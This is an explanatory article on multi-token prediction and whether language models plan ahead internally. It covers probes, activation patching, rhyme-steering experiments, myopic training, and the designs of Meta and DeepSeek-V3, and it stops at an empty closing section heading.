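# Multi-token prediction and internal planning in language models

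## What would it mean for a language model to plan ahead?

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and computes a probability for each token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Picking one token, appending it and running the program again produces a longer text. Nearly all language models learn by next-token prediction, in which the model is trained to give high probability to the token that follows each prefix of a text. Multi-token prediction is a variant in which the model predicts several upcoming tokens from each position, usually including the next one.

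Multi-token prediction is appealing partly because a model that can guess several tokens at once can write faster, and partly because such a model might plan further ahead. Whether it does is hard to assess because researchers use "planning" for at least three different things and sometimes take evidence for one as evidence for another.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" in a test. If each word counts as one token, the sentence has eight tokens.

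Most current language models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, at that token's position. Each layer updates every vector in two steps. An attention mechanism fetches information from other positions, and a feedforward block then processes the result. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes these steps as a read followed by a computation. Attention can fetch information only from earlier positions, so the vector at "is" can draw on "financial" and "records" but not on "an" or "accountant", which come later.

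A hidden state is the vector a transformer computes at one position after one layer. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, has 64 layers, so the six words up to "is" produce 384 hidden states, each with 5,120 numbers. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at "is" to compute a probability for each of the 151,936 tokens in its vocabulary. When it predicts the word after "an", attention can still use what earlier layers computed at "is", and could carry a plan forward this way, if there is one.

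### What next-token training rewards

The standard measure of error in training, the cross-entropy loss, adds up one penalty per token:

$$L_1 = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $P_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At the position of "is", the correct next token is "an". The penalty there is 0.69 if the model gives "an" a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if it gives "an" a probability of 0.1. Training computes how each parameter affects the total penalty and shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it.

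The tokens after the bar in the formula come from the training text. Suppose the model has read as far as "is" and gives "a", the more common article, a higher probability than "an". It incurs a large penalty, but its input at the next position still reads "is an", and it must predict "accountant" from there. Training on the true preceding tokens, regardless of what the model would have written, is called teacher forcing. During generation, however, a model that has written "a" must continue from "a", and "accountant" no longer fits. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that debates about next-token prediction often conflate these two situations.

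People call the next-token objective short-sighted because each penalty concerns a single token, and during training the model never has to continue from its own bad choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan report a growing belief that a model trained this way is merely a gifted improviser. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) argue that teacher forcing "latches on local patterns" and neglects the hard decisions in a text. Hanna and Ameisen similarly suspect that training puts little pressure on a model to prepare for a word like "accountant" when predicting "an", because the training text supplies the correct article even if the model fails to prepare.

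A perfect next-token predictor would still reproduce any distribution of texts, however much forethought went into writing them. This follows from the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. For example, to give "an" the right probability, a model has to account for which nouns are likely to follow, so even the ordinary next-token loss rewards some looking ahead.

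A common reply is that real predictors are imperfect and their errors accumulate. With a 1% chance of error per token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is over 86%. Bachmann and Nagarajan think this reply misses the deeper problem, and they seem right. Accumulated errors can make a model botch a plan while generating, but they worry that on some tasks, training with teacher forcing never produces an accurate predictor in the first place. The chain rule doesn't rule this out, since it only proves that such a predictor exists.

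If multi-token prediction covers two tokens, the model at "is" has to predict both "an" and "accountant" before either appears in its input. The hypothesis is that this training makes a model plan more. This is plausible because the hidden states at "is" must carry some information about "accountant" for the loss to be low. But a model could use that information only for the extra prediction and still choose the article without it.

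### Three things that people call planning

In the loosest usage, a model plans if a hidden state contains information about a later token before the model writes that token. A neutral name for this is a lookahead representation. Hanna and Ameisen object that this is far too little to count as planning. They give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. One could read many of its future tokens from its hidden states, but the task requires no planning. Milder cases are common in text, where later words are often easy to guess from earlier ones.

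A stricter use of "planning" depends on why the information is there. Wu and colleagues ask whether a model computes something at one position for the sake of later positions, which they call pre-caching, or whether features that serve the present prediction also happen to be useful later, which they call breadcrumbs. The two cases differ in how training put the information there, and the hidden state might look exactly the same in both.

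Planning in the full sense means working out something about a later token and using it to choose an earlier one. Hanna and Ameisen set two requirements for this. An internal representation of the later word must cause the model to write that word, and the same representation must shape the words that lead up to it. They call the second requirement backward planning. The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" doesn't meet the second requirement. A model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and that representation may later cause it to write the word, but the model doesn't need that representation to write "is".

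Choosing "an" because "accountant" will follow counts as planning ahead. In Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found internal features that represent "accountant" and are already active at "is", only two tokens earlier. When they switched off such features in examples that a model had got right, the probability of "an" fell, which shows that the model's choice of "an" depends on the word it is expecting to write next.

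This case also shows that full planning does not require the model to compute anything for the purpose of predicting a later token. The representation of "accountant" immediately helps the model predict the article, so training could produce it even if it optimized the computation at each position only for predicting the next token.

### A rhyme that is present but unused

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the end of the first line determines the sound that the second must end with. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and let them write the second, which might end in "night". They then looked at the hidden states at the line break, about eight tokens before the rhyme.

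Their first tool was a probe, a small model trained to read specific information from hidden states. It multiplied the hidden state by a matrix and turned the result into a probability for each token. They trained it on 1,000 couplets and tested it on 200 others. In the largest model from each of the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the probe identified the coming rhyme word clearly more often from the hidden state at the line break than from the one at the first word of the new line. But in ordinary prose, probes for the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing by word frequency. So the large models hold a lookahead representation of the rhyme at the line break.

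Their second tool was an intervention, which changes a hidden state while the model is running and records what happens to the output. Ma and Rui ran each model on a second version of the line, ending in "fear" instead of "fright", copied the hidden states from one position of that run into the original run, and counted how often the couplet now rhymed with "fear". This technique is known as activation patching. With five pairs of lines and 20 samples for each, the rates (in per cent) for patching every layer at once were:

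| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

In Qwen and Llama, a probe can read the rhyme at the line break, but overwriting it there makes almost no difference. These models apparently go back to the rhyme word itself, "fright", when they need the sound. Ma and Rui suggest that if attention at the line break reaches strongly to the rhyme word, the sound will be copied there whether or not anything later uses it. Of the 14 models they tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the copy at the line break.

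Even the Gemma result falls short of showing planning in the full sense. Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme at the end of the line, so their experiment shows that the line break controls the ending, but not that the ending influences the words before it. They also tested only five pairs of lines, and the rate at Gemma's best single layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs.

The other models may still plan some of their rhymes, however. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models with steering, which adds a vector to a hidden state. The vector was the average difference between lines that rhyme on one sound and lines that rhyme on another. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed both the rhyme in the next line and the words leading up to it. For example, Gemma2 9B had continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will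 sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues tested whether the new wording led towards the new rhyme by removing the first line and the final word, then having the model fill in the final word. The model supplied the steered rhyme about as often as it supplied the original rhyme for lines written without steering.

Hanna and Ameisen found weaker evidence of planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They could also change the rhyme by steering, in about 40% of cases for the larger models, but the steered model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after words it had written under steering than after the original words. The setup may partly explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, which contained the old rhyme, and continued steering while they measured, which could make a small effect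 of the wording hard to detect. The evidence for planning in the full sense in couplets is therefore decent but not conclusive.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A probe can show that information is present in a hidden state, but not that the model uses it. Even showing presence requires care, because a flexible probe may memorise its training examples or compute the answer itself from cruder information. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Internal Planning in Language Models* that probe scores also depend on the size of the probe and the amount of data. Researchers can help guard against these problems by comparing the probe with a baseline such as word frequency, or by choosing a target that the probe could not compute from the input alone, as Wu and colleagues did in their synthetic experiments.

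Interventions can supply that evidence, but to show planning in the full sense, they must change the words before the target to suit it. A crude intervention may just break the model, so Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, exclude cases in which steering produces nonsense. Ma and Rui raise another doubt about their own Gemma result, which is that a hidden state might influence the output only when someone inserts it artificially, and not when the model runs normally.

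Neither method explains why a model learned to compute something. Because the answer depends on training, Wu and colleagues change the training so that the loss at one position no longer shapes the hidden states at earlier ones.

Task scores establish none of the three. Gloeckle and colleagues report that a model with 13 billion parameters solved 12% more problems on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, after multi-token training than a comparable next-token model. More planning would explain that, but so would anything else that makes for a better predictor. The same good answer can also come from different machinery. Earlier work had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the company Anthropic, prepares the words "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Nainani and colleagues gave that line to the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, which replied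 with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The rhyme is perfectly good, yet their search found no planning behind it: the features for "habit" began to matter only at the final word. (A search of this kind can miss things, so the finding is weaker than proof that no plan existed.)

Low scores can also be misleading, because a model may represent a coming word and still fail to choose the article that fits it. The Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often wrote "a" where "accountant" required "an". Hanna and Ameisen still found features for the coming noun in these models, and when they multiplied the activity of those features by five, the probability of "an" rose sharply.

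## Does next-token training already reward preparing for later tokens?

Next-token training does reward preparing for later tokens. The loss adds up one penalty per token, and each penalty also trains the computation at earlier positions, because the prediction depends on it. To predict "accountant" at the position of "an", a transformer uses attention to fetch what its layers computed at "is", "records" and the other earlier words. If a slightly different hidden state at "is" would have made "accountant" more probable, training shifts the parameters towards producing that hidden state.

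### How a later penalty changes an earlier computation

Training works from the gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed. Wu and colleagues split the gradient up by position. A transformer uses the same parameters $\theta$ at every position, but one can imagine that position $i$ has its own copy, $\theta_i$. Let $\ell_j$ be the average penalty at position $j$, and $\ell$ the sum of these penalties. Because attention only looks back, $\ell_j$ depends on the copies $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_j$ and on no later ones. With all the copies set equal to $\theta$, the chain rule of calculus gives

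$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

Each term measures how the computation at position $i$ affects the penalty at position $j$. The terms with $i = j$ reward a position for predicting its own next token. The terms with $i < j$ reward it for producing hidden states that help with later predictions. The accountant sentence has seven predictions, which give 28 terms, and 21 of these have $i < j$.

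The sum of those 21 terms may be small. Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient over the training of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. The part with $i = j$, which comes from predicting the immediate next token, was consistently larger, but later tokens also contributed to the gradient.

The $i < j$ terms don't reward the model for writing a word that makes the rest of the sentence easier to predict, because under teacher forcing the next word always comes from the training text. The penalty for "accountant" can change what the model stores at "is", but it can make "an" more likely than "a" there only indirectly, if the prediction of the article also uses what is stored. Multi-token prediction adds more terms to this sum, but the $i < j$ terms already train the model to store information that helps predict later tokens.

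### Separating pre-caching from breadcrumbs

The $i < j$ terms might make little difference in practice, since only pre-caching depends on them. If the features that best predict "an" also help predict "accountant" later, training on the next token alone would produce them, as breadcrumbs.

Wu and colleagues therefore train models with those terms removed, a method they call myopic training. Each position still attends to the hidden states of earlier positions, but through a detached copy, so no gradient flows back to them. The matrices that attention applies to this copy are treated as part of the attending position and are still trained. A myopically trained model can therefore learn to find and use information at earlier positions, but it does not learn to store information there for later use.

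The myopia gap is how much higher the loss is for the best possible myopic model than for the best possible ordinary one. An experiment can only estimate it by training one of each. Wu and colleagues also prove that training without the $i < j$ terms ends in a properly myopic solution, meaning one where no change to the present computation would improve the present predictions, given the past hidden states. The proof assumes a convex loss, which has a single lowest point. Neural networks' losses aren't convex, so the proof gives a reason to trust the method but doesn't guarantee that it works for them.

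The gap can be small even when a model does a lot of pre-caching. A model might lose much of its accuracy on the next token and gain only slightly more on later tokens, so its overall performance would drop little without pre-caching. To check for this, Wu and colleagues define the local myopia bonus. It is the improvement in an ordinarily trained model's next-token predictions if the computation at the current position served only the next token, with the hidden states from earlier positions held fixed. They estimate it by training a second model that uses the first model's frozen hidden states for those earlier positions. A large bonus would mean that the ordinary model had been giving up accuracy on the next token to improve its predictions of later ones.

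### A task that demands preparation

To see whether a transformer can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues built a task with numbers in place of words. At each of 64 positions, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a coin flip $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$, and must output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

If the coin shows 0, the model only has to repeat $x_n$. If it shows 1, the model needs the sines of the ten previous inputs. The answer at position $n$ never uses $\sin(10 x_n)$, so a model that computes it there is pre-caching.

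The models had two layers. The first can compute $\sin(10 x_n)$ at every position, and the second can then fetch ten of these sines and add them up. A model that doesn't compute the sines in advance must fetch ten raw numbers in the second layer and compute all ten sines in a single feedforward block, which is far harder for a network of the same size.

With $p = 0.3$, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.0030 and myopic training 1.03. Both losses are divided by $p$, the share of positions that are difficult. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26, so the myopic model had learned very little. Probes confirmed that after the first layer, the ordinary model's hidden state carried the sine of the current input and of no earlier one. A linear probe could not have computed that sine from the raw number, so the model must have computed it.

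The ordinary model prepared even when the preparation would usually go unused. At $p = 0.01$, there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will use a given sine, yet the ordinary model reached 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model.

Wu and colleagues also tested a less contrived task, multiplication. They trained models on products of numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of either five or ten. Padding zeros are trivial to predict, so a model has spare computation at those positions. The ordinary model did better with the longer padding, getting 99% of products of two five-digit numbers right, and apparently used the spare computation to work on the multiplication. The myopic model did worse with the longer padding, falling from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the longer input also made it harder for the myopic model's attention to find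 the right digits, so missing preparation may not explain the whole drop.

These results show that a transformer can learn to prepare for later tokens from a loss that scores each position only on its own prediction. But the sine task was designed so that no other strategy would work well, and models may be able to predict text well without preparing.

### How much text models prepare

For text, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter design from OpenAI, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. They compared four versions:

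| Version | What the model can read from earlier positions | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hidden states that later penalties have helped to shape | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Hidden states trained only for their own next token | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | Frozen hidden states of the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| Past cut off | Nothing | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, which means that the myopic model gives the correct token a probability about 11% lower on a typical (geometric) average. Removing access to the past raises the loss by 2.05, so hidden states that weren't trained to be useful later still provide about 94% of the benefit of having a past. The local myopia bonus is only 0.02, so the ordinary model doesn't give up much next-token accuracy to help later predictions either. These results support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that breadcrumbs explain most of what GPT-2 does.

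The remaining 0.12 looks like pre-caching. On a longer sample from a collection of books, the myopic model was slightly better at the beginning of a passage, where it has few earlier tokens to use and can devote all its computation to the next one, but it fell behind as the number of earlier tokens grew. However, the training passages were 64 tokens long, so the experiment could hardly detect preparation that helps hundreds of tokens later.

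Larger models seem to prepare more for later tokens. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million upwards. This is the main evidence that pre-caching increases with scale, but it is weaker than the GPT-2 result because the Pythia runs started from pretrained checkpoints. The 10 million short passages were too few to train the larger models from scratch. Every myopic run therefore began with whatever pre-caching the model had learned in ordinary training. Some of it may have survived, which would make the gap too small. The switch to myopic training may also have disrupted the larger models more, either because they relied more on pre-caching or simply because they had more to disrupt.

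The training settings also varied with model size. The 2.8-billion-parameter model used batches of 64 passages and the smallest models used batches of 512, so the largest model took eight times as many steps as the smallest on the same data. The extra steps of myopic training could widen the gap even if model size had no effect. The trend is plausible, but a clean test would require training each size from scratch.

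Neither result shows whether these models plan in the full sense. The choice of "an" showed that such planning doesn't require pre-caching, and in the sine task a model can pre-cache without choosing anything based on what comes later. Because of the myopia gap, a multi-token model has to be compared with a next-token model of the same size that has already learned some preparation.

### What one hidden state reveals

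Other researchers have asked how much information about upcoming text an ordinary model's hidden states contain, regardless of why it is there. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They asked whether the hidden state at "in" already contains information about "York" as well as "New".

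Their most successful method copied the hidden state at "in" into the last position of an unrelated prompt and let the model continue from there. Stock phrases such as "tell me more about" worked poorly as prompts, so they trained an artificial prompt, ten vectors that don't correspond to words, to extract as much information as possible from the hidden state. With this prompt, the model correctly predicted the token after next in over 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for a baseline built from counts of token pairs. The method worked best in the middle layers, whereas the immediate next token was easiest to read in the last layer.

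The 48% figure is generous because Pal and colleagues supplied "New" as part of the input when they tested for "York", and the layers above the transplant could still process it. The model could therefore get from "New" to "York" even if the hidden state recorded only that the text was about a place in Manhattan. Linear probes, which used only the hidden state, were right about 25% of the time at the middle layer where the trained prompt did best. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text, and the trained prompt did much better on such text. It was right 95% of the time when the model was at least 90% confident of its next token, and 26% of the time when the model's confidence was below 30%.

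The experiment is therefore evidence of lookahead representations, the loosest sense of planning. It can't distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, and it did not test whether GPT-J uses "York" to choose "New".

### Asking an ordinary model for several tokens at once

Research on faster generation has also found information about later tokens in language models. In *Your LLM Knows the Future*, a paper from Apple, Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model the question "what is two plus two?" followed by a few meaningless placeholder tokens. At the placeholders, the correct words of the answer were among the model's 200 most probable tokens. After some training with placeholders, they were among the top ten.

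One sum is weak evidence, but Samragh and colleagues also measured the effect on different kinds of task. They added small trainable components to Tulu3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and trained them to predict the tokens that belong at eight placeholders. The components act only at the placeholders, so they don't change how the model behaves elsewhere. The model then checked the guesses against what it would have written one token at a time and kept those that matched, a method called speculative decoding. It produced 3.17 tokens per step on average, compared with one in ordinary generation and a possible maximum of nine. The average was 5.35 for programming exercises and 1.91 for questions about obscure facts.

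Even the smallest version of the added components gave a reasonable speed-up. Samragh and colleagues take this as a sign that the pretrained model already held most of the knowledge and further training only organised it.

Goel, Gagrani and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing*, skipped the training. Their placeholder was the average of the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. With one placeholder and 29 guesses for the token after next, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters produced 1.65 and 1.73 tokens per step, so one of the 29 guesses was right about two-thirds of the time. A second placeholder brought no improvement, and a third lowered the averages to 1.51 and 1.57. This may be partly because the method limited the total number of guesses, so guessing more distant tokens left fewer guesses for the nearest one.

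Both studies show that an ordinary model can often predict the next few tokens before writing any of them. However, the placeholders pass through every layer, and the model does new computation at each one. "Four" may not be present in any hidden state until the model processes a placeholder. These results are therefore weaker evidence for lookahead representations than a probe on an unmodified hidden state would be, and they are not evidence for planning in the full sense. They also depend heavily on how predictable the text is, which Samragh and colleagues suggest is why code and mathematics gained most.

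### Changing the plan for a rhyme

Interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku show something much closer to planning in the full sense. After the line about the carrot, the model normally writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Nainani and colleagues recount that when researchers suppressed the model's features for "rabbit" at the line break, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. The same kind of intervention at other positions had no effect on the rhyme.

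The researchers could also insert their own plan. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", the model originally wrote about a "peaceful night". When the researchers switched on features for "green" at the line break, it instead wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Across 25 randomly chosen poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

This is planning, and more than a stored rhyme, because the "rabbit" features also affect the words in between. They promote other features that prepare a comparison, and these help to produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose a different lead-in that suited "habit". This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's requirements. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or the tools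 don't always detect it.

It is hard to tell from Claude 3.5 Haiku what next-token training rewards. The model is a finished assistant, and developers train assistants further after the next-token stage, so it could have learned to plan during that later training.

### Planning before instruction tuning

Nainani and colleagues compared the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has had only its initial training, with the version later tuned to follow instructions. Their test for planning has two parts. First, a feature must raise a later token's probability more than almost any other token's. Second, suppressing the feature must change the next token and at least one token on the way to the later one, and must remove the later token from the output.

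They applied the test to 60 short programming tasks that the tuned model could solve. It planned in 13 of them and improvised in 11, and the other 36 fitted neither label. One task was to arrange digits into the largest possible number, and the model began with `digits.sort()`. A feature for "sort" was active just before it wrote "digits". When they suppressed that feature, the program began with `max_num =`, never sorted anything and failed its tests. This is planning in the full sense, two or three tokens ahead, and it resembles choosing "an" in preparation for "accountant".

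Other cases are less convincing. For a formula containing $(n+2)$, Nainani and colleagues traced the plan for the "2" back to the first layer at the word "find" in the instructions. But their prompts open with a stock sentence in which "find" comes before the words that name the task. At "find", the model has no information about which formula it will need, so the feature there can hardly be a plan for the "2". Suppressing that feature probably disturbed something more general that the model used later. If the test can be wrong in this way, some of the 13 planning cases may be wrong too.

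The base model solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model had planned. The base model may be worse at planning, or tasks that call for planning may just be harder. The base model's internal features are more informative. On the formula task, it had features for the correct "2" and also for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. It wrote the wrong formula, but wrote the correct one when Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus-sign feature. They conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose between plans and does not create the ability to plan. A handful of programs from one small model is weak evidence for that conclusion, but it is some of the most direct evidence available that planning can emerge before any later training rewards it.

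## How do language models learn to predict several tokens at once?

Developers train a language model to predict several tokens at once by adding outputs at each position that predict later tokens. Designs differ in what information each added output receives and in whether training on its errors updates the whole model or only the added parts. The extra loss can make the model plan further ahead only if it changes the hidden states the model uses to choose its next token.

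### Forerunners from 2018 and 2020

Multi-token prediction began as a way to translate faster. *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models* (Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit, 2018) modified a transformer that translates English into German. In the transformer's final step, a matrix turns the last hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A new feedforward layer just before this step produced $k$ vectors at each position instead of one, and the same matrix turned each vector into a prediction for a different upcoming token.

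The model then wrote in rounds. It guessed the next $k$ tokens, checked the guesses against its own next-token predictions, and kept them up to the first mismatch. In an example from the paper, the guesses are "in", "the" and "bus". But the model's most probable next token after "in the" is "car", so it keeps "in the" and begins the next round from there. The finished translation is the same as the one the model would have written by picking the most probable token at each step.

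The model can check all of a round's guesses in one pass, because a transformer can compute its predictions for every position of a given text in parallel. The same pass also produces the guesses for the next round. If every guess were right, a text of $m$ tokens would take about $m/k + 1$ passes instead of $m$.

Qi, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *ProphetNet*, were after better text, not faster text. Their model read a passage $x$ and wrote a summary of it, or a question about it, $y$. They worried that teacher forcing makes a model overfit to local word combinations, so they trained it on a weighted sum of losses:

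$$L = -\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \alpha_j \sum_t \log P_\theta(y_{t+j} \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The term with $j = 0$ is the ordinary next-token loss, and the weights $\alpha_j$ set how much the later tokens count. Qi and colleagues used $n = 2$ with equal weights. Each of the $n$ predictions had its own series of hidden states, which ran through every layer of the decoder and attended to the main hidden states. These series shared their parameters with the main one, so Qi and colleagues could switch them off after training and keep an ordinary transformer.

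They designed this loss to get the model to plan, and wrote that it "explicitly encourages" this. But their experiments measured only the quality of the summaries and questions, so they did not show that the model planned.

### Meta's parallel heads

An extra series of hidden states through every layer is expensive. The design that Gloeckle and colleagues developed at Meta runs most of the model only once. A shared trunk $f_s$ processes the text, and $n$ heads then read its output. Each head $f_{h_i}$ is a single transformer layer and predicts the token $i$ places ahead. All heads use the same unembedding $f_u$, the matrix that turns a vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

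$$P_\theta(x_{t+i} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f_u(f_{h_i}(f_s(x_1, \dots, x_t)))\big)$$

Head 1 is the ordinary next-token predictor. The loss adds up the penalties of all the heads at all positions:

$$L_n = -\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(x_{t+i} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

With $n = 1$, this is the ordinary loss $L_1$. With $n = 4$, the setting Gloeckle and colleagues used most, the loss has four equally weighted terms at each position, three of which are for predicting tokens beyond the next one.

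By summing the heads' log-probabilities over $i$, the loss treats the upcoming tokens as independent of one another given the text so far, which they clearly aren't. Suppose a sentence could equally well continue with "an accountant" or "a bookkeeper". Head 1 correctly gives "an" and "a" a probability of 0.5 each, and head 2 correctly does the same for the two nouns. Together, the heads give the ungrammatical "an bookkeeper" a probability of 0.25.

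A predictor without this flaw would need a probability for every pair of tokens, or about a billion numbers for a vocabulary of 32,000. *Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator* (2025) therefore calls independent predictions "only a crude approximation to the true joint." The flaw matters when the model uses all the heads to write several tokens at once, but does no direct harm when it writes with head 1 alone.

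Memory is a practical obstacle because each head produces a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position, and training needs a gradient for every score. In a model with the dimensions of Qwen3-32B, four heads would produce 607,744 scores per position, compared with 5,120 numbers in the hidden state. Stern and colleagues had earlier faced the same problem, so they trained one randomly chosen output on each batch of text.

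Gloeckle and colleagues take the heads in turn instead:

1. The trunk processes the text once.
2. Head 1 makes its predictions and computes how its loss would change with the trunk's output. The program stores this gradient and deletes the scores.
3. Each further head does the same, and the program adds its gradient to the stored one.
4. The summed gradient flows back through the trunk in a single pass.

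Running the heads one at a time gives the same result as running them together, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Only one head's scores are in memory at any time, so peak memory grows as $O(V + d)$ instead of $O(nV + d)$, where $n$ is the number of heads, $V$ is the vocabulary size and $d$ is the length of a hidden state.

Gloeckle and colleagues found that four-token training took 7% to 22% longer, with the largest overhead for the smallest model, although they advertise the method as adding no training time. They attribute the overhead to an inefficiency in their code that they say a better implementation would remove.

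To compare the models fairly, researchers keep the number of parameters equal by removing one layer from the trunk for each layer they add as an extra head. For example, they would compare a 32-layer next-token model with a four-token model that has a 28-layer trunk and four one-layer heads. The four-token model uses only 29 of its layers when it predicts just the next token, which puts it at a slight disadvantage.

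They also tried stacking the heads, so that each one works on the output of the head before it, but this brought no significant improvement over parallel heads. A stacked head's input has been processed further than a parallel head's, but it still doesn't include the token that actually came next.

### DeepSeek-V3's sequential modules

The Chinese company DeepSeek chose a design that supplies the missing tokens. Its DeepSeek-V3 model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the main model predicts the next token in the usual way, and a chain of $D$ modules predicts $D$ further tokens.

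Module $k$ starts from two vectors. One is $h_t^{k-1}$, the representation of position $t$ from the previous module or, for the first module, from the main model. The other is the embedding of the true token $x_{t+k}$, the vector with which the model represents that token before any processing. The module normalises both to a similar scale (RMSNorm), joins them end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix $M_k$, which brings it back to the length of one hidden state:

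$$h_t'^{\,k} = M_k\,[\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_t^{k-1});\ \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{Emb}(x_{t+k}))]$$

A single transformer block then processes these vectors for all positions that have a token $k$ places ahead, where $T$ is the length of the text. Finally, the main model's own output head turns the result into probabilities for the token after $x_{t+k}$:

$$h_{1:T-k}^{k} = \mathrm{TRM}_k(h_{1:T-k}'^{\,k}), \qquad P_{t+k+1}^{k} = \mathrm{OutHead}(h_t^{k})$$

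Each module has its own cross-entropy loss $L^k$. DeepSeek averages these losses over the modules, multiplies the average by a weight $\lambda$ and adds it to the ordinary next-token loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{MTP}} = \frac{\lambda}{D} \sum_{k=1}^{D} L^k$$

DeepSeek-V3 itself has only one such module (the report gives $D = 1$), so it predicts the next token and one more. Later papers sometimes get this wrong. For instance, *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2026) states that the model learned to predict the next three tokens. DeepSeek set $\lambda$ to 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens of training and to 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion.

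The extra prediction therefore accounts for only 23% of the total weight in the first phase and 9% in the second, compared with 75% for the later tokens in a four-token model from Meta.

With $D = 1$, the module at position $t$ predicts the same token that the main model predicts at position $t+1$. The main model makes this prediction by running $x_{t+1}$ through all 61 of its layers. The module has only one block, so it depends on useful computation that the main model has already done at position $t$.

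This is presumably what DeepSeek means when it suggests that the objective may let a model "pre-plan its representations". DeepSeek also gives a simpler benefit, which is that each passage of text provides more training signal.

DeepSeek also made its comparisons differently from Meta. It added the module on top of a complete model and removed it before testing. The models were therefore the same size when tested, but the one with the module used more parameters and computation during training.

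### One phrase through both designs

The sentence about financial records shows what information each predictor has. Suppose the text has reached "records" and both designs must predict the next four tokens, which are "is", "an", "accountant" and the full stop. DeepSeek's design would need three modules for this. DeepSeek-V3 has one, so only the first two rows of the table apply to it.

| Token to predict | What a parallel head receives | What the sequential design receives |
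|---|---|---|
| is | The text up to "records" | The text up to "records" |
| an | The text up to "records" | The text up to "records", plus "is" |
| accountant | The text up to "records" | The text up to "records", plus "is an" |
| . | The text up to "records" | The text up to "records", plus "is an accountant" |

Meta's third head has to spread its probability over every profession that fits, whether it takes "a" or "an". DeepSeek's second module would receive the article "an" as input and could rule out "bookkeeper". The difference is larger for the full stop. The fourth parallel head has to predict that the sentence ends after exactly three more words, whereas the sequential module receives the whole sentence as input and only has to predict whether it is complete.

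The modules receive the additional tokens as plain embeddings, and the trunk's hidden state at "records" is the same whether or not a module later adds "is an" to it. In both designs, then, the trunk has to compute this hidden state before any of the four tokens appear. At "is", the hidden state has to help Meta's second head predict "accountant" before the article is known, whereas DeepSeek-V3's module at the same position already has "an" in its input.

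### Discarding the extra parts or writing faster with them

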